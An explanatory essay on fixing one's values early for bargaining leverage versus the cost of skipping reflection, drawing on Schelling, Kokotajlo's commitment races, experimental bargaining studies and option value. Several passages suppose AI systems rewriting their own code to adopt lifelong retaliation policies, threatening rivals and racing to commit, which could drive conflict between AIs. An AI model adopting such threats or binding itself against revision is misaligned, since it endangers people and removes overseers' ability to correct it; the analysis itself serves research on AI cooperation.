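# Committing to values early: bargaining leverage against the cost of skipping reflection

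## What is early value commitment, and why might it pay?

Early value commitment means fixing one's ultimate goals, and what one will demand for them, before finishing thinking about which goals are worth pursuing. The idea comes from bargaining theory and decision theory. Much of the recent writing on it concerns how advanced AI systems might bargain with one another, but a property dispute can illustrate its main features.

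Suppose a brother and sister, Paul and Ruth, inherit a large estate. Neither can use it until both sign an agreement dividing it, and a court fight would consume its entire value. Paul has wanted to graze cattle there for years and no longer asks himself whether he should. He has also signed a contract that would ruin him if he accepted less than 70% of the land. Ruth does not yet know what she wants. She might plant a forest, or sell her share and fund a hospital, and she expects to choose better after another year of reading and talking to people. Paul shows her the contract. If Ruth cares only about what happens from here on, she signs for 30%, because a lawsuit would leave her nothing to put toward a forest or a hospital.

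If neither of them had committed in advance, they would probably have split the estate evenly, so Paul gained an extra 20% of it through the contract. That extra share is his leverage. Ruth is an undecided agent, meaning that she has left her values open because she expects reflection to improve them. Reflection is the learning and reasoning through which she might revise her values in ways she would endorse. Paul skipped reflection. If a year of the same reading would have turned him against cattle, he now owns most of the estate but has a plan for it that he would have rejected.

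### Chicken and the demand game

The game of Chicken is the standard model of a contest that rewards stubbornness. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. In the table, driver A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **A drives straight** | +1, −1 | −1000, −1000 |

Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and least wants the crash. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Chicken has two in which one driver swerves and the other does not, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one of them over the other. (In a third, each driver goes straight with a probability of one in a thousand.)

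Now A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window where B can see. B must choose between −1 and −1000, so B swerves. A has done better by having fewer options. With these numbers, swerving is better for B even if B is unsure that the wheel is gone, as long as B thinks the chance of A driving straight is above one in a thousand. The worse the crash, the less believable A's commitment has to be.

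The demand game is closer to the estate case. Two players simultaneously claim shares of a pie of size 1. If the claims x and y add up to 1 or less, each player gets what they claimed. If they add up to more, both get nothing, which is called breakdown when the claims are commitments that neither side can drop. The best reply to a claim of x is 1 − x, so every division of the whole pie is an equilibrium, whether 50/50, 70/30 or even 99/1. Schelling (1956) described the resulting problem in *An Essay on Bargaining*: wherever the two sides settle, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it.

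If each player can only settle or hold out for 0.7, the demand game becomes Chicken. Two players who settle get 0.5 each, a lone holdout gets 0.7 and leaves 0.3, and two holdouts get nothing. A player does better to settle only if the chance that the other will hold out is above 40%, which is far higher than one in a thousand. A commitment has to be more convincing when breakdown does less harm.

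### Giving up one's own options

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling explains that a bargainer can gain by irreversibly giving up its freedom to choose. Strength, skill and money may not help much if the other side knows that the bargainer would give way in the end. Schelling recalled getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, then seeing it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

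The 1956 essay illustrates this with a house sale. The seller knows that the buyer would pay up to $20,000. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which the buyer forfeits $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which exceeds what the house is worth to them, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

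The bet works only if the seller can see it and nobody can cancel it, and the second condition is harder to meet than it looks. Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. So a commitment can be more or less irrevocable. In bargaining, a commitment is a step that either prevents an agent from changing a later choice, as the missing steering wheel does, or leaves the agent worse off for changing it, as Paul's contract does.

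Credibility is a separate matter, because it depends on what the other side believes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how the United States might assure rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI against them. It defines a commitment more loosely, as a pledge to do or not do something in future, so a credible commitment is a pledge that adversaries believe. One tool it discusses, the "foreclosure guarantee", works like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, but it gives up the option to attack, so the same tactic can support a promise of restraint as well as a demand.

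Schelling also considered another way for the buyer to make the $16,000 limit true, which closely resembles early value commitment. If the buyer likes the house because it is close to their business, they could move the business. The house would then be worth only $16,000 to them, and they could prove it. But they would be no better off, because they would pay $4,000 less for a house worth $4,000 less to them. An agent that changes or freezes its values to bargain better runs the same kind of risk. How much it loses depends on how far the frozen values fall short of the ones it would otherwise have reached.

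### Values, demands and policies

A party's values are what it ultimately wants its share for. Paul fixed his values and his demand together, but he could have fixed either alone. He could have settled on cattle but made no commitment about his share, taking whatever he could get. Ruth could have fixed only her demand by signing a contract like his, binding her to insist on at least half of the estate, while still having no idea what to do with it.

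She could also commit to a policy, which is a rule for responding to whatever the other side demands. For example, she could accept an even split from anyone, but go to court against anyone who has bound themselves to demand more. What Ruth does would then depend on Paul. Researchers on AI bargaining often write such rules as programs. In Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), each agent picks a program that uses information about the other agent's program to determine what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. One example program demands 100% if it can prove that the other side would eventually accept. Otherwise, it accepts no less than 50% and fights if the two sides disagree.

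*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws a similar distinction between unconditional commitments and those that depend on what others do. It suggests that unconditional commitments that an agent makes alone may be the easiest to achieve, since they require only some means of shaping one's own incentives or options. An agent in a hurry will probably be able to make only an unconditional demand, because a good conditional policy takes more thought and some way of inspecting the other side.

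Even if people can fix their demands and policies separately from their values, they might still fix their values early for leverage, because real desires are hard to fake. Schelling remarked that a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man, and that threats of revenge come most easily to people who really are vengeful. If Paul would rather lose everything than run a smaller ranch, he isn't bluffing when he tells Ruth so. Values also supply reasons for sticking to a demand. Schelling observed that a union can hardly insist on a wage of $2.07½ when $2.02¼ would do nearly as well, but it can insist on a principle, such as profit sharing, that happens to yield $2.07½.

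The third reason is that a party handing its bargaining over to a successor can bind the successor by choosing what it wants. Schelling's example was an insurance company, which can threaten to sue more convincingly than the driver it represents because it has its own reputation to protect. DiGiovanni includes changes to an agent's values among the commitments it could make for this sort of purpose. None of these reasons shows that leverage always requires settled values, and an agent that could get the leverage from a demand alone would have no bargaining reason to stop reflecting.

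### The pull towards committing first

In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo turned Schelling's tactic into a general worry about rational agents. He defines a consequentialist narrowly, as an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions. It does not care how its options came about. If someone has arranged matters so that refusing a demand leads to disaster, the consequentialist gives in because the alternative is worse. It punishes the culprit only if doing so brings some future benefit.

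In ordinary life, refusing to give in usually helps to deter future demands. A child who hands over lunch money invites more bullying, so even a purely calculating child might keep it. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo accepts this but argues that the stakes are sometimes so high, or the effects on reputation so weak, that making a single large concession is still better than fighting. He adds that the advantage of committing early can persist even when the parties interact repeatedly and reputation matters a lot. He bases this on the folk theorem, a result in game theory showing that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones.

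When two consequentialists bargain, each knows that the other will yield to a commitment it cannot change, so each wants to commit first. If they are dividing a pie, the one who moves first can get much more than half. Kokotajlo describes such agents as both "bullies" and "cowards" because they threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in when someone else makes a credible threat.

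Which agent counts as "first" here depends mainly on the order in which the agents learn about each other, not on the calendar, because an agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. Suppose A binds itself on Tuesday without having thought about B, and B, a far better predictor, worked out on Monday that A would do this. Although B made its prediction before A committed, B must treat A's commitment as a fact and work around it, so B's superior knowledge doesn't help it.

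Schelling described a similar case in which bargainers bind themselves by letter, and each letter takes effect when its author signs it. If two letters cross in the post, both parties are bound to incompatible positions and there is no sale. A party who cannot receive letters may have the advantage, provided the other side knows this, because the other side cannot dissuade them from committing.

A consequentialist that thinks carefully about bargaining will consider who else is out there and what they will insist on, and each discovery of that kind may give it a reason to yield. So it has a motive to bind itself before it has thought very much. It also has a motive to learn more before doing anything drastic, and it will strike some balance between the two. Kokotajlo claims that the race to commit first pushes agents to bind themselves earlier than would be best for them as a group. The comparison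 is with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to pass or to grab a growing pot. Both gain if they keep passing, but each wants to grab one turn before the other does. Agents that bind themselves this early may do so foolishly, or their commitments may conflict, as could happen between two AI systems with slightly different standards of fairness.

Kokotajlo labelled these claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, though in a note added in September 2020 he ranked the problem among the most important things to be thinking about. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that rivals are consequentialists in the narrow sense, and critics deny that a sensible agent would give in so readily. It also applies to commitments of every kind, not specifically to values, but it gives a reason why an agent might stop reflecting sooner than it would if it were alone in the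 world.

An anecdote in Kokotajlo's essay shows what ending reflection too soon could look like. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from its starting beliefs, even when a later observation makes another act look better. Kokotajlo writes that becoming updateless is like making a whole bunch of commitments at once. After first learning of the idea, Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless from then on, but was later glad that the resolution wasn't binding.

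### Software that can bind itself

People are bad at binding themselves because they can break their oaths, and the other side knows it. Software may not share this weakness, though much of what follows is still a forecast. Kokotajlo points out that an AI system able to edit its own code could simply adopt a lifelong policy of retaliation, whereas the fictional avenger Inigo Montoya adopted his only after his father was murdered. An AI might also be able to prove what it had done by letting the other side read its code or audit a subordinate agent's instructions. DiGiovanni lists interpretability tools, which show what is happening inside a model, among the things AI systems might develop to make their commitments verifiable.

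Some of the building blocks already exist in theory. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses one-time programs, which run exactly once and provably delete their secrets, and AI agents that run inside sealed hardware. Such an agent could credibly forget an earlier offer, which no human can do, and so could not use that offer to build a reputation for toughness. The paper suggests that bargaining might go faster as a result. The same kind of hardware might also have a less friendly use, because a machine that could prove what it had never read would have the advantage of Schelling's unreachable letter-writer.

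Provable commitments can help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) recounts a solution for programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Two copies of that program cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a different one. But agents can just as easily use commitments to back demands, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment problems among seven factors that can lead AI systems into conflict, collusion or failures of coordination.

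The people who build such systems face Paul and Ruth's choice on behalf of somebody else. They can fix today's values in the system or leave its values open to revision. If they fix the values, they may make a bargaining commitment without noticing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it from going astray. The group warns in its 2026 research agenda that if a war between AIs had killed every human who could approve, the rule would also block a change of values meant to make threats less destructive.

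Some reasons to leave values open have nothing to do with war. Standard decision theory shows that free information is worth having. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory to agents that refine their values, and proves a similar result for value refinement. But waiting can also mean missing the chance to make a deal. In one of the futures that Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes, the United States and China agree to share some future resources while both are still unsure which of them would otherwise dominate. Such a deal depends on that uncertainty, which may end before everyone has finished reflecting.

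Whether early value commitment is worthwhile therefore depends on three quantities. The first is leverage, the extra share that a committer obtains compared with bargaining in which nobody has committed. In Paul's case, this is 20% of the estate. The second is the loss from acting on unreflected values. If a better-informed Paul would consider his cattle ranch half as good a use of the land as the one he would then choose, his retained value is one half, and his 70% of the estate is worth only 35% to him by that later standard. The third is the risk of breakdown, which here is the chance that Ruth had signed a contract of her own before she saw his.

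## How much can an early committer extract?

Leverage is easiest to work out when only one side can commit. Two parties are dividing a pie of size 1, and one of them, the committer, can no longer accept less than a share x. The rival knows this and cannot change it. If they fail to agree, the committer gets nothing and the rival gets a fallback payoff b. A rival that cares only about its own payoff accepts whenever 1 − x is larger than b, so the committer can demand almost 1 − b.

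With b = 0.2, the committer could demand 0.79, and the rival would take the remaining 0.21 because refusing would leave it with 0.2. If we round the demand up to 0.8, the committer's leverage over an even split is 0.3. Another reasonable benchmark is for two uncommitted bargainers to share equally the 0.8 that agreement adds to what the rival could get alone. The rival would then end up with 0.6 and the committer with 0.4, so the leverage over this benchmark is 0.4.

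In the estate dispute, b was zero because a lawsuit would have consumed everything, so Paul could have asked for nearly all of the land. One reason to ask for less is that a committer may not know b. Suppose the rival's fallback is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and only the rival knows which. The average is still 0.2, but a demand of 0.8 now fails half the time and yields 0.4 on average, less than an even split. The best demand is just under 0.6, which every possible rival would accept. Not knowing b cuts the committer's leverage from 0.3 to 0.1.

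Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), in *To Commit or not to Commit?*, tested a related model in which two parties negotiate over a public good and each knows only its own costs of contributing. In the model, a commitment by one party makes agreement less likely, but in the laboratory this effect was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for people who do not simply maximise their payoffs.

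People also demand much less than 1 − b when they do know b. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs divided 12 euros, and one player could commit to a minimum share before the other proposed a division. Without agreement the proposer got 2 euros and the committer got nothing, so a self-interested committer should have held out for 10, but nobody did. Commitments averaged about 6.4 euros across this game and a version in which both players could commit. When only one player could commit, committers earned about the same as proposers, although by the last of 16 rounds they earned about 2.3 euros more than players in the same role who could not commit.

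Reciprocity could explain these results, since a modest commitment gives the proposer less reason to retaliate. The subjects were students dividing small sums, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents with other motives. But it does show how much the figure of 1 − b depends on the assumption that a rival will accept any improvement on its fallback. Some decision theorists reject that assumption.

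### Commitments that are doubted, broken or missed

Suppose the rival thinks the committer is really bound with probability p. If the rival refuses, it gets b when the commitment is real and, we assume, half the pie when the commitment is a bluff. With b = 0.2, refusing is worth 0.2p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 − 0.3p. The committer can therefore demand up to 0.5 + 0.3p, so its leverage is 0.3p beyond an even split. At p = 0.5, the commitment is worth an extra 0.15 of the pie.

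A commitment that fails in view of the other side does similar damage. In Schelling's house sale, the third party might release the buyer from the bet while the seller is watching. If commitments fail this way 10% of the time, and the two sides then split evenly, a committer who would otherwise get 0.8 gets 0.77 on average.

The committer does worse if the rival misses the commitment altogether, because the committer is still bound by its demand for 0.8 of the pie. A rival who doesn't see the commitment claims half, the two claims add up to 1.3, and there is no agreement. If the rival sees it with probability w, the committer's average payoff is 0.8w. This is 0.72 when w is 0.9, and if w is below 0.625 the committer would have done better by settling for half.

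A rival who hasn't seen the committer's demand might still guess it. In *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining*, Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) studied a game in which the first player names a demand and the second learns of it with probability w. The second player can accept or reject the demand if informed of it, and otherwise makes its own claim, as in the demand game. The game they studied has many equilibria, so they selected one by risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safest when players are unsure which one the other has in mind. The selected equilibrium gives the first player 1/(2 − w) of the pie. That is half when the second player never sees the demand, the whole pie when it always does, and 91% when w is 0.9. In this last case, an uninformed second player is supposed to anticipate the 91% demand and claim only the remaining 9%.

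Very few people will give up most of a pie because they merely suspect that the other side has committed. Sixty people, mostly students, played 60 rounds of the game. As w rose from 0.1 to 0.9, making the second player likelier to see the demand, first players' average demand rose only from 50% to 59%. When w was 0.9, uninformed second players claimed 45% on average. In 21 of the 49 encounters with an uninformed second player, neither side got anything.

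### Does a little noise destroy the advantage?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that the first mover's advantage disappears if there is even slight noise in what the second mover sees.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the claim with a game that shows how this could happen. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first, and the names of the moves are simplified here to "tough", "soft", "yield" and "stand firm".

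| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is tough** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is soft** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader plays tough, the follower yields, and the leader earns 4.80. Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays tough, it will dismiss any sign of softness as an error and yield regardless. But then the leader can play soft and earn 6.40, so the follower's certainty is unjustified. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises has the leader playing soft and the follower standing firm, as they would if the follower couldn't see the leader's move at all.

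Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. In Huck and Müller's game with 1% noise, there is another equilibrium in which the leader plays tough 99% of the time. The follower always yields after seeing a tough move, and yields about 49% of the time after seeing a soft one. A move that looks soft is equally likely to come from a soft leader or a misread tough one, so the follower can't do better than randomise. The rate at which it yields also makes the leader indifferent between playing tough and soft. As the noise shrinks, the outcome approaches the one under perfect observation.

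The experiment favoured van Damme and Hurkens. With 1% noise, the number of leaders playing tough rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise it rose from 7 to 14. (With no noise at all it went from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller put down mainly to boredom.)

The rival might also not bother to observe the commitment. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, even a small cost of observing the leader makes commitment worthless in many standard games, though its value returns if players are less than fully rational. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second mover pay for a more precise signal and finds a randomised equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

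A perfectly visible commitment lets a bargainer choose how to divide a pie, and noise can take that choice away. The harm is different in Huck and Müller's game, where the leader is tempted to act less aggressively once the follower has yielded. A bargainer whose rival claims only 0.2 has no such temptation, because 0.8 is the most it can ask for. By Bagwell's reasoning, then, an 80/20 split remains an equilibrium when the rival sees the demand imperfectly, but 50/50 and 20/80 are equilibria too.

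### When backing down is merely expensive

The committer so far has been either completely bound or not bound at all, but Paul could have broken his contract by accepting a loss. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models bargainers whose commitment power comes entirely from what they would lose by backing down.

Each period begins like the demand game, with simultaneous demands z₁ and z₂. But if the demands exceed the pie by an amount d, the players enter a concession stage instead of immediately getting nothing. Each either sticks to their demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves over. Accepting carries a concession cost that grows with d, the amount given up. If both stick, the old demands lapse and the players make new ones in the next period, but both have lost something through the delay.

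*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) analyses an earlier one-round version that shows why greed can backfire. Let the concession cost be k times d, with k = 1 for both players, and let both get nothing if both stick. Player 1 demands 0.95. Player 2 demands 0.2 rather than the remaining 0.05, so the demands exceed the pie by 0.15. Conceding would leave player 2 with 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, so player 2 sticks. Player 1 would then get 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 by conceding and nothing by sticking, so player 1 concedes. Player 2 has the stronger commitment because player 1's demand left player 2 almost nothing to accept.

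This reasoning rules out extreme divisions. With linear costs k₁ and k₂, the possible equilibrium divisions of the whole pie are those that satisfy

k₂/(1 + k₁) ≤ z₂/z₁ ≤ (1 + k₂)/k₁.

When both players' cost of conceding is 1, player 1's share can be anywhere from one third to two thirds. If player 1's cost rises to 4, the range becomes two thirds to five sixths. Player 1 gains from this cost without ever incurring it, because the two demands are compatible in equilibrium and neither player has to concede.

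In the 2023 model, Dutta obtains a similar range for players who know each other well enough to avoid any plan that both of them like less than another plan they would follow in the same situation. Economists call such plans renegotiation-proof. Dutta then makes concession ever more expensive for both players while holding the ratio of their costs fixed. The range shrinks to a single division, which is an instance of the Kalai bargaining solution. This solution fixes a ratio in advance and gives the two players the largest gains over no agreement that stand in that ratio. In Dutta's limit, the ratio is

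u₁/u₂ = γ(1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁).

Here u₁ and u₂ are the players' utilities from their shares, and γ is player 1's concession cost divided by player 2's, for very small concessions. The discount factor δ is the fraction of its value that a payoff keeps if it arrives one period later.

If the players are equally patient and value the pie the same way, player 1 needs concession costs four times as high as player 2's to get 0.8 of the pie. If player 2 then quadruples its costs, the split is even again. An early committer can therefore gain a lot in this model, but only while its rival finds it much easier to back down. This result also depends on the players knowing each other's costs and avoiding wasteful plans. If they don't avoid such plans, the model also has equilibria with delay.

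### How settled values could become leverage

These calculations don't depend on whether anyone's values are settled. Suppose Ruth had decided on a forest years ago. When Paul shows her his contract, she compares a forest on 30% of the land with no forest, and she signs. A consequentialist with settled values concedes for the same reason as an undecided one. Settled values give an agent leverage only if they make conceding worse for the agent, make its demand more credible, or let it state the demand sooner.

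The cost of conceding has the best support in Dutta's model. Dutta's examples of it include voters who punish a leader for retreating, a union official who might lose the job, and loss of face. In the late 1980s, Canada publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters of its Arctic archipelago, and public feeling on the issue left its negotiators little room to compromise with the United States. A person or a nation with a settled conviction may well suffer more from giving ground. (The Canadian negotiators later got round the problem by leaving sovereignty out of the discussion, so this kind of commitment can be less durable than it looks.)

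But wanting the pie more has the opposite effect. Dutta borrows an example from Kalai in which two equally patient players with equal concession costs divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth a dollar to either player, they get 50 chips each. If each chip is instead worth three dollars to player 1, player 1 gets only 25 chips, and both end up with 75 dollars. If player 1's concession cost also triples, the formula gives them 50 chips each again, so player 1 gains nothing by caring three times as much about both the chips and the humiliation of backing down.

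So if Paul only comes to love cattle more, he gains no leverage and may lose some. He gains leverage if he comes to hate backing down more than his love of cattle would justify, for instance because he thinks that accepting under 70% would betray his family. The contract had the same effect without requiring him to have any view about cattle. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), people chose their own cost of backing down. Fewer than 40% set it high enough to make their commitment fully credible, even though the other side tended to offer more when they did. Many people evidently don't use this leverage even when they can get it without changing what they want.

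Settled values might do more for credibility. In the example with b = 0.2, leverage rises from 0.09 to 0.27 if the rival's belief in the commitment rises from 30% to 90%, and a long record of wanting one thing could produce some of that rise. But the rival has to believe the agent would refuse a smaller share, and wanting cattle is poor evidence of that. If Ruth knows that Paul wants cattle and thinks he is coolly rational, she can infer that he would rather graze 30% of the estate than none of it, and that could make it easier for her to pressure him into accepting less.

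A settled principle is more useful here than a settled desire. *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016) distinguishes "hard leverage", which comes from a binding commitment, from "soft leverage", which comes from appealing to a division that stands out as the natural one. Settled values can provide soft leverage, as profit sharing did for Schelling's union. But a principle supports only the demand that follows from it, so a bargainer who argues from equal treatment will find it hard to ask for 80%.

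Speed is a weaker argument for committing early. An agent that knows what it wants can make its demand while its rival is still thinking, but Ruth could have been just as quick, because land she can sell is useful for almost any purpose. Settled values save time mainly when the things being divided differ in kind, such as river frontage and timber, and a bargainer has to know which to fight for.

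An early demand can also turn out to be too large. *Preemption or Wait and See?* considers two parties who must share a surplus of uncertain size. Each can commit before learning the size or wait until both have seen it. If one party commits to demanding 0.8 and the surplus turns out to be 0.9, only 0.1 is left for a rival whose fallback is 0.2, so the talks fail. Committing early is still the best choice when the uncertainty is small enough. When it is larger, the best choice depends on the likely sizes and on how much the parties dislike risk. Speed is therefore most valuable when the surplus is uniform and its size is well known, which is also when an undecided agent can most easily name a demand.

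### The advantages of waiting

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, power comes from being able to wait. Two players take turns proposing a division, and every refusal delays the payoff by one round. A proposer has to offer the responder as much as the responder could get by refusing and making the next proposal. If both players have discount factor δ and the proposer keeps x, then 1 − x = δx, so the proposer keeps 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.53 when δ is 0.9.

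With different discount factors and no commitment by either player, the same reasoning gives the first proposer a share of (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂). If player 1 proposes first and its discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while player 2's stays at 0.9, player 1's share rises from 0.53 to 0.69. If player 2 is the more patient one instead, with a discount factor of 0.95 to player 1's 0.9, player 1 gets about 0.34.

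Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) tested this in *Patience Is Power*. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each round of disagreement postponed payment by a week for one player and by a month for the other. The players facing weekly delays did better, as Rubinstein's model predicts, but on average the effect was less than 3.5% of the pie, since about half of all opening offers were even splits. The advantage was no longer significant when everyone had to wait an extra week for any payment.

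An undecided agent could gain from being more patient. Paul loses a season of grazing for every season without an agreement, while Ruth planned to spend the year reading anyway. Suppose Paul's discount factor is 0.9 and Ruth's is 0.95, so that she loses half as much from each delay. In Dutta's limit, that would cancel the advantage Paul would have from concession costs twice as high as hers. But patience helps only if commitments expire and the parties keep talking. Paul's contract had no expiry date, so Ruth couldn't have got more than 30% by waiting. An undecided agent may also need resources urgently, and then it has no advantage in patience.

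In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) change Rubinstein's game so that both players can commit, at a small cost, to a minimum share at the start of each round, before one of them proposes a division. Each commitment lasts only for that round. They find that the player who responds to the first offer does better than the player who makes it.

The proposer has no reason to commit. It can offer exactly the minimum the responder has chosen and keep the rest, so a commitment of its own would only cost money. The responder can predict this, so it commits to the most the proposer would be willing to give. Suppose there is one round, the proposer would get 0.2 if it failed, and δ is 0.9. Failure is then worth 0.18 to the proposer, so the responder commits to 0.82 and gets it. This is the 1 − b calculation again, with b = 0.18. As the number of rounds grows and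 the cost of committing approaches zero, the shares become the reverse of Rubinstein's. With δ at 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.47 and the responder gets 0.53.

This is a weaker argument for delay than the phrase "second-mover advantage" suggests, because the responder moves second only in answering an offer. It commits before it hears that offer, and would lose its advantage if it waited until afterwards. By staying uncommitted, the proposer can adjust to whatever the responder has done, which at least avoids a collision. Miettinen and Perea's players always agree in the first round, but only because their commitments lapse at the end of each round. If the commitments carried over, some of the pie would be lost.

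## What is lost by fixing values before reflection, and what by waiting?

A bigger share helps an agent only if the agent uses it well. Suppose Paul fells the old woodland on his part of the estate to make pasture. If he later decides the woodland was the best thing about the estate, he can't restore it. Ruth avoids that mistake by waiting, although waiting has disadvantages too. Environmental economists worked on almost the same problem in the 1970s, and their answer gives a way to measure what Paul could lose.

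### Option value

The standard account of irreversible decisions comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out its simplest form. In each of two periods, an owner chooses whether to develop land or preserve it. Development is irreversible, so an owner who develops in the first period has nothing left to decide in the second. An owner who preserves the land in the first period can still do either in the second, and by then knows what each would bring.

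Suppose developed land will be worth 60 in the second period, while wild land is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Wild land is worth 50 on average, so an owner who plans by averages will develop it. But an owner who waits can keep the land wild if wild land turns out to be worth 100, and develop it otherwise. This yields 80 on average, and the extra 20 is the option value of waiting.

In general, if preserved land will bring B₀ in the second period and developed land will bring B₁, the option value is

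E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁]),

where E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. In the first term the owner learns and then chooses, and in the second the owner chooses on the averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns nothing useful can still do whatever looked best beforehand. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk either. It does require both learning and the freedom to postpone: information is no use to someone who has already built on the land. Fisher remarks that generations of cost-benefit analysts, Fisher included, have simply replaced uncertain benefits with their averages, which leaves option value out.

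The gains lost by waiting can exceed the value of keeping the option open. If developing the land immediately would bring in an extra 30 during the first period, the owner should do it, despite an even chance of later wishing the land were still wild.

The original result covers all-or-nothing choices and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested. Economists disagree about how far it extends beyond these, as Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. For example, a firm may have to buy machines now but be able to hire workers after it learns its product's price. The prospect of learning can make it buy either fewer machines or more, depending partly on how easily workers can replace them. Narain and colleagues think real exceptions to the rule are probably unimportant in practice. Still, an agent that can fix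 its values by degrees shouldn't assume that expecting to learn more is always a reason to fix less.

### From land to values

Unlike the landowner, who knows what they want but is unsure of the facts, Ruth is unsure what she will want. She would rather have both the forest and the hospital open to her than be limited to either, even though she will end up choosing one. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) proved that people with preferences of this kind behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes. So we can treat reflection in the same way as news about the land.

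Suppose reflection would overturn an agent's present values with probability π and otherwise confirm them. If it would overturn them, resources spent on the old values keep only a fraction w of the worth they could have had. The retained value is then

r = (1 − π) × 1 + π × w = 1 − π(1 − w).

If there is a one in five chance that Paul would turn against cattle, and he would then think the ranch half as good as the alternative, r is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. His 70% of the estate is then worth as much as 63% put to its best use. If the chance is one in two and he would then think the ranch only a fifth as good, r is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and his 70% is worth only 42%. The loss, π(1 − w), is the option value of reflection per unit of resources, provided that his present values are his best guess.

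The fraction w measures how much the goals of the old and new values overlap. Two moral outlooks that differ on a lot may share the goal of keeping people healthy and safe, and then w is high. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay defending a period of reflection before humanity settles space, argues that w could be close to zero for a powerful civilisation, because technologically advanced societies get much more of what they aim for than of anything else. Its example is a civilisation that maximises the satisfaction of desires when only pleasure matters. A cattle ranch may keep some of its hedgerows by accident, but a civilisation able to rearrange whole star systems would probably leave less to accident.

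The fraction w can even be negative. Totalism, a theory of population ethics, measures a population by its total welfare. Critical-level views subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding it up, so people below the threshold lower the total. If the threshold is 2, a billion people with a welfare of 1 each are worth a billion units to a totalist and minus a billion to a critical-level theorist. In that case w is −1, and even a one in five chance of being wrong lowers r to 0.6.

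But uncertainty about future values doesn't always make waiting worthwhile. *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models a society that is using up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil, which its descendants may value more or less than the present generation does. If the possible increases and decreases in value balance out on average, the best policy is to consume the oil exactly as fast as if tastes would never change. The descendants would use the remaining oil at the same pace whether they valued it a lot or a little, so learning their tastes wouldn't alter the plan.

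Likewise, if a year of reading could change only how keen Ruth is on forests, and a forest would remain her first choice either way, she might as well plant one now. So π should count only changes of mind that would change what the agent does.

### Whose standards count?

The formula measures the value of Paul's ranch by the standards he would reach after reflection, and he might ask why those should matter. He wants to graze cattle, and 70% of the estate is enough to graze a great many. If he doesn't think the views he would hold after reflection should guide him now, he has lost nothing and r = 1. The formula can't show that he is wrong, and it gives a reason to wait only to an agent that already wants to act on the values it would reach by thinking further.

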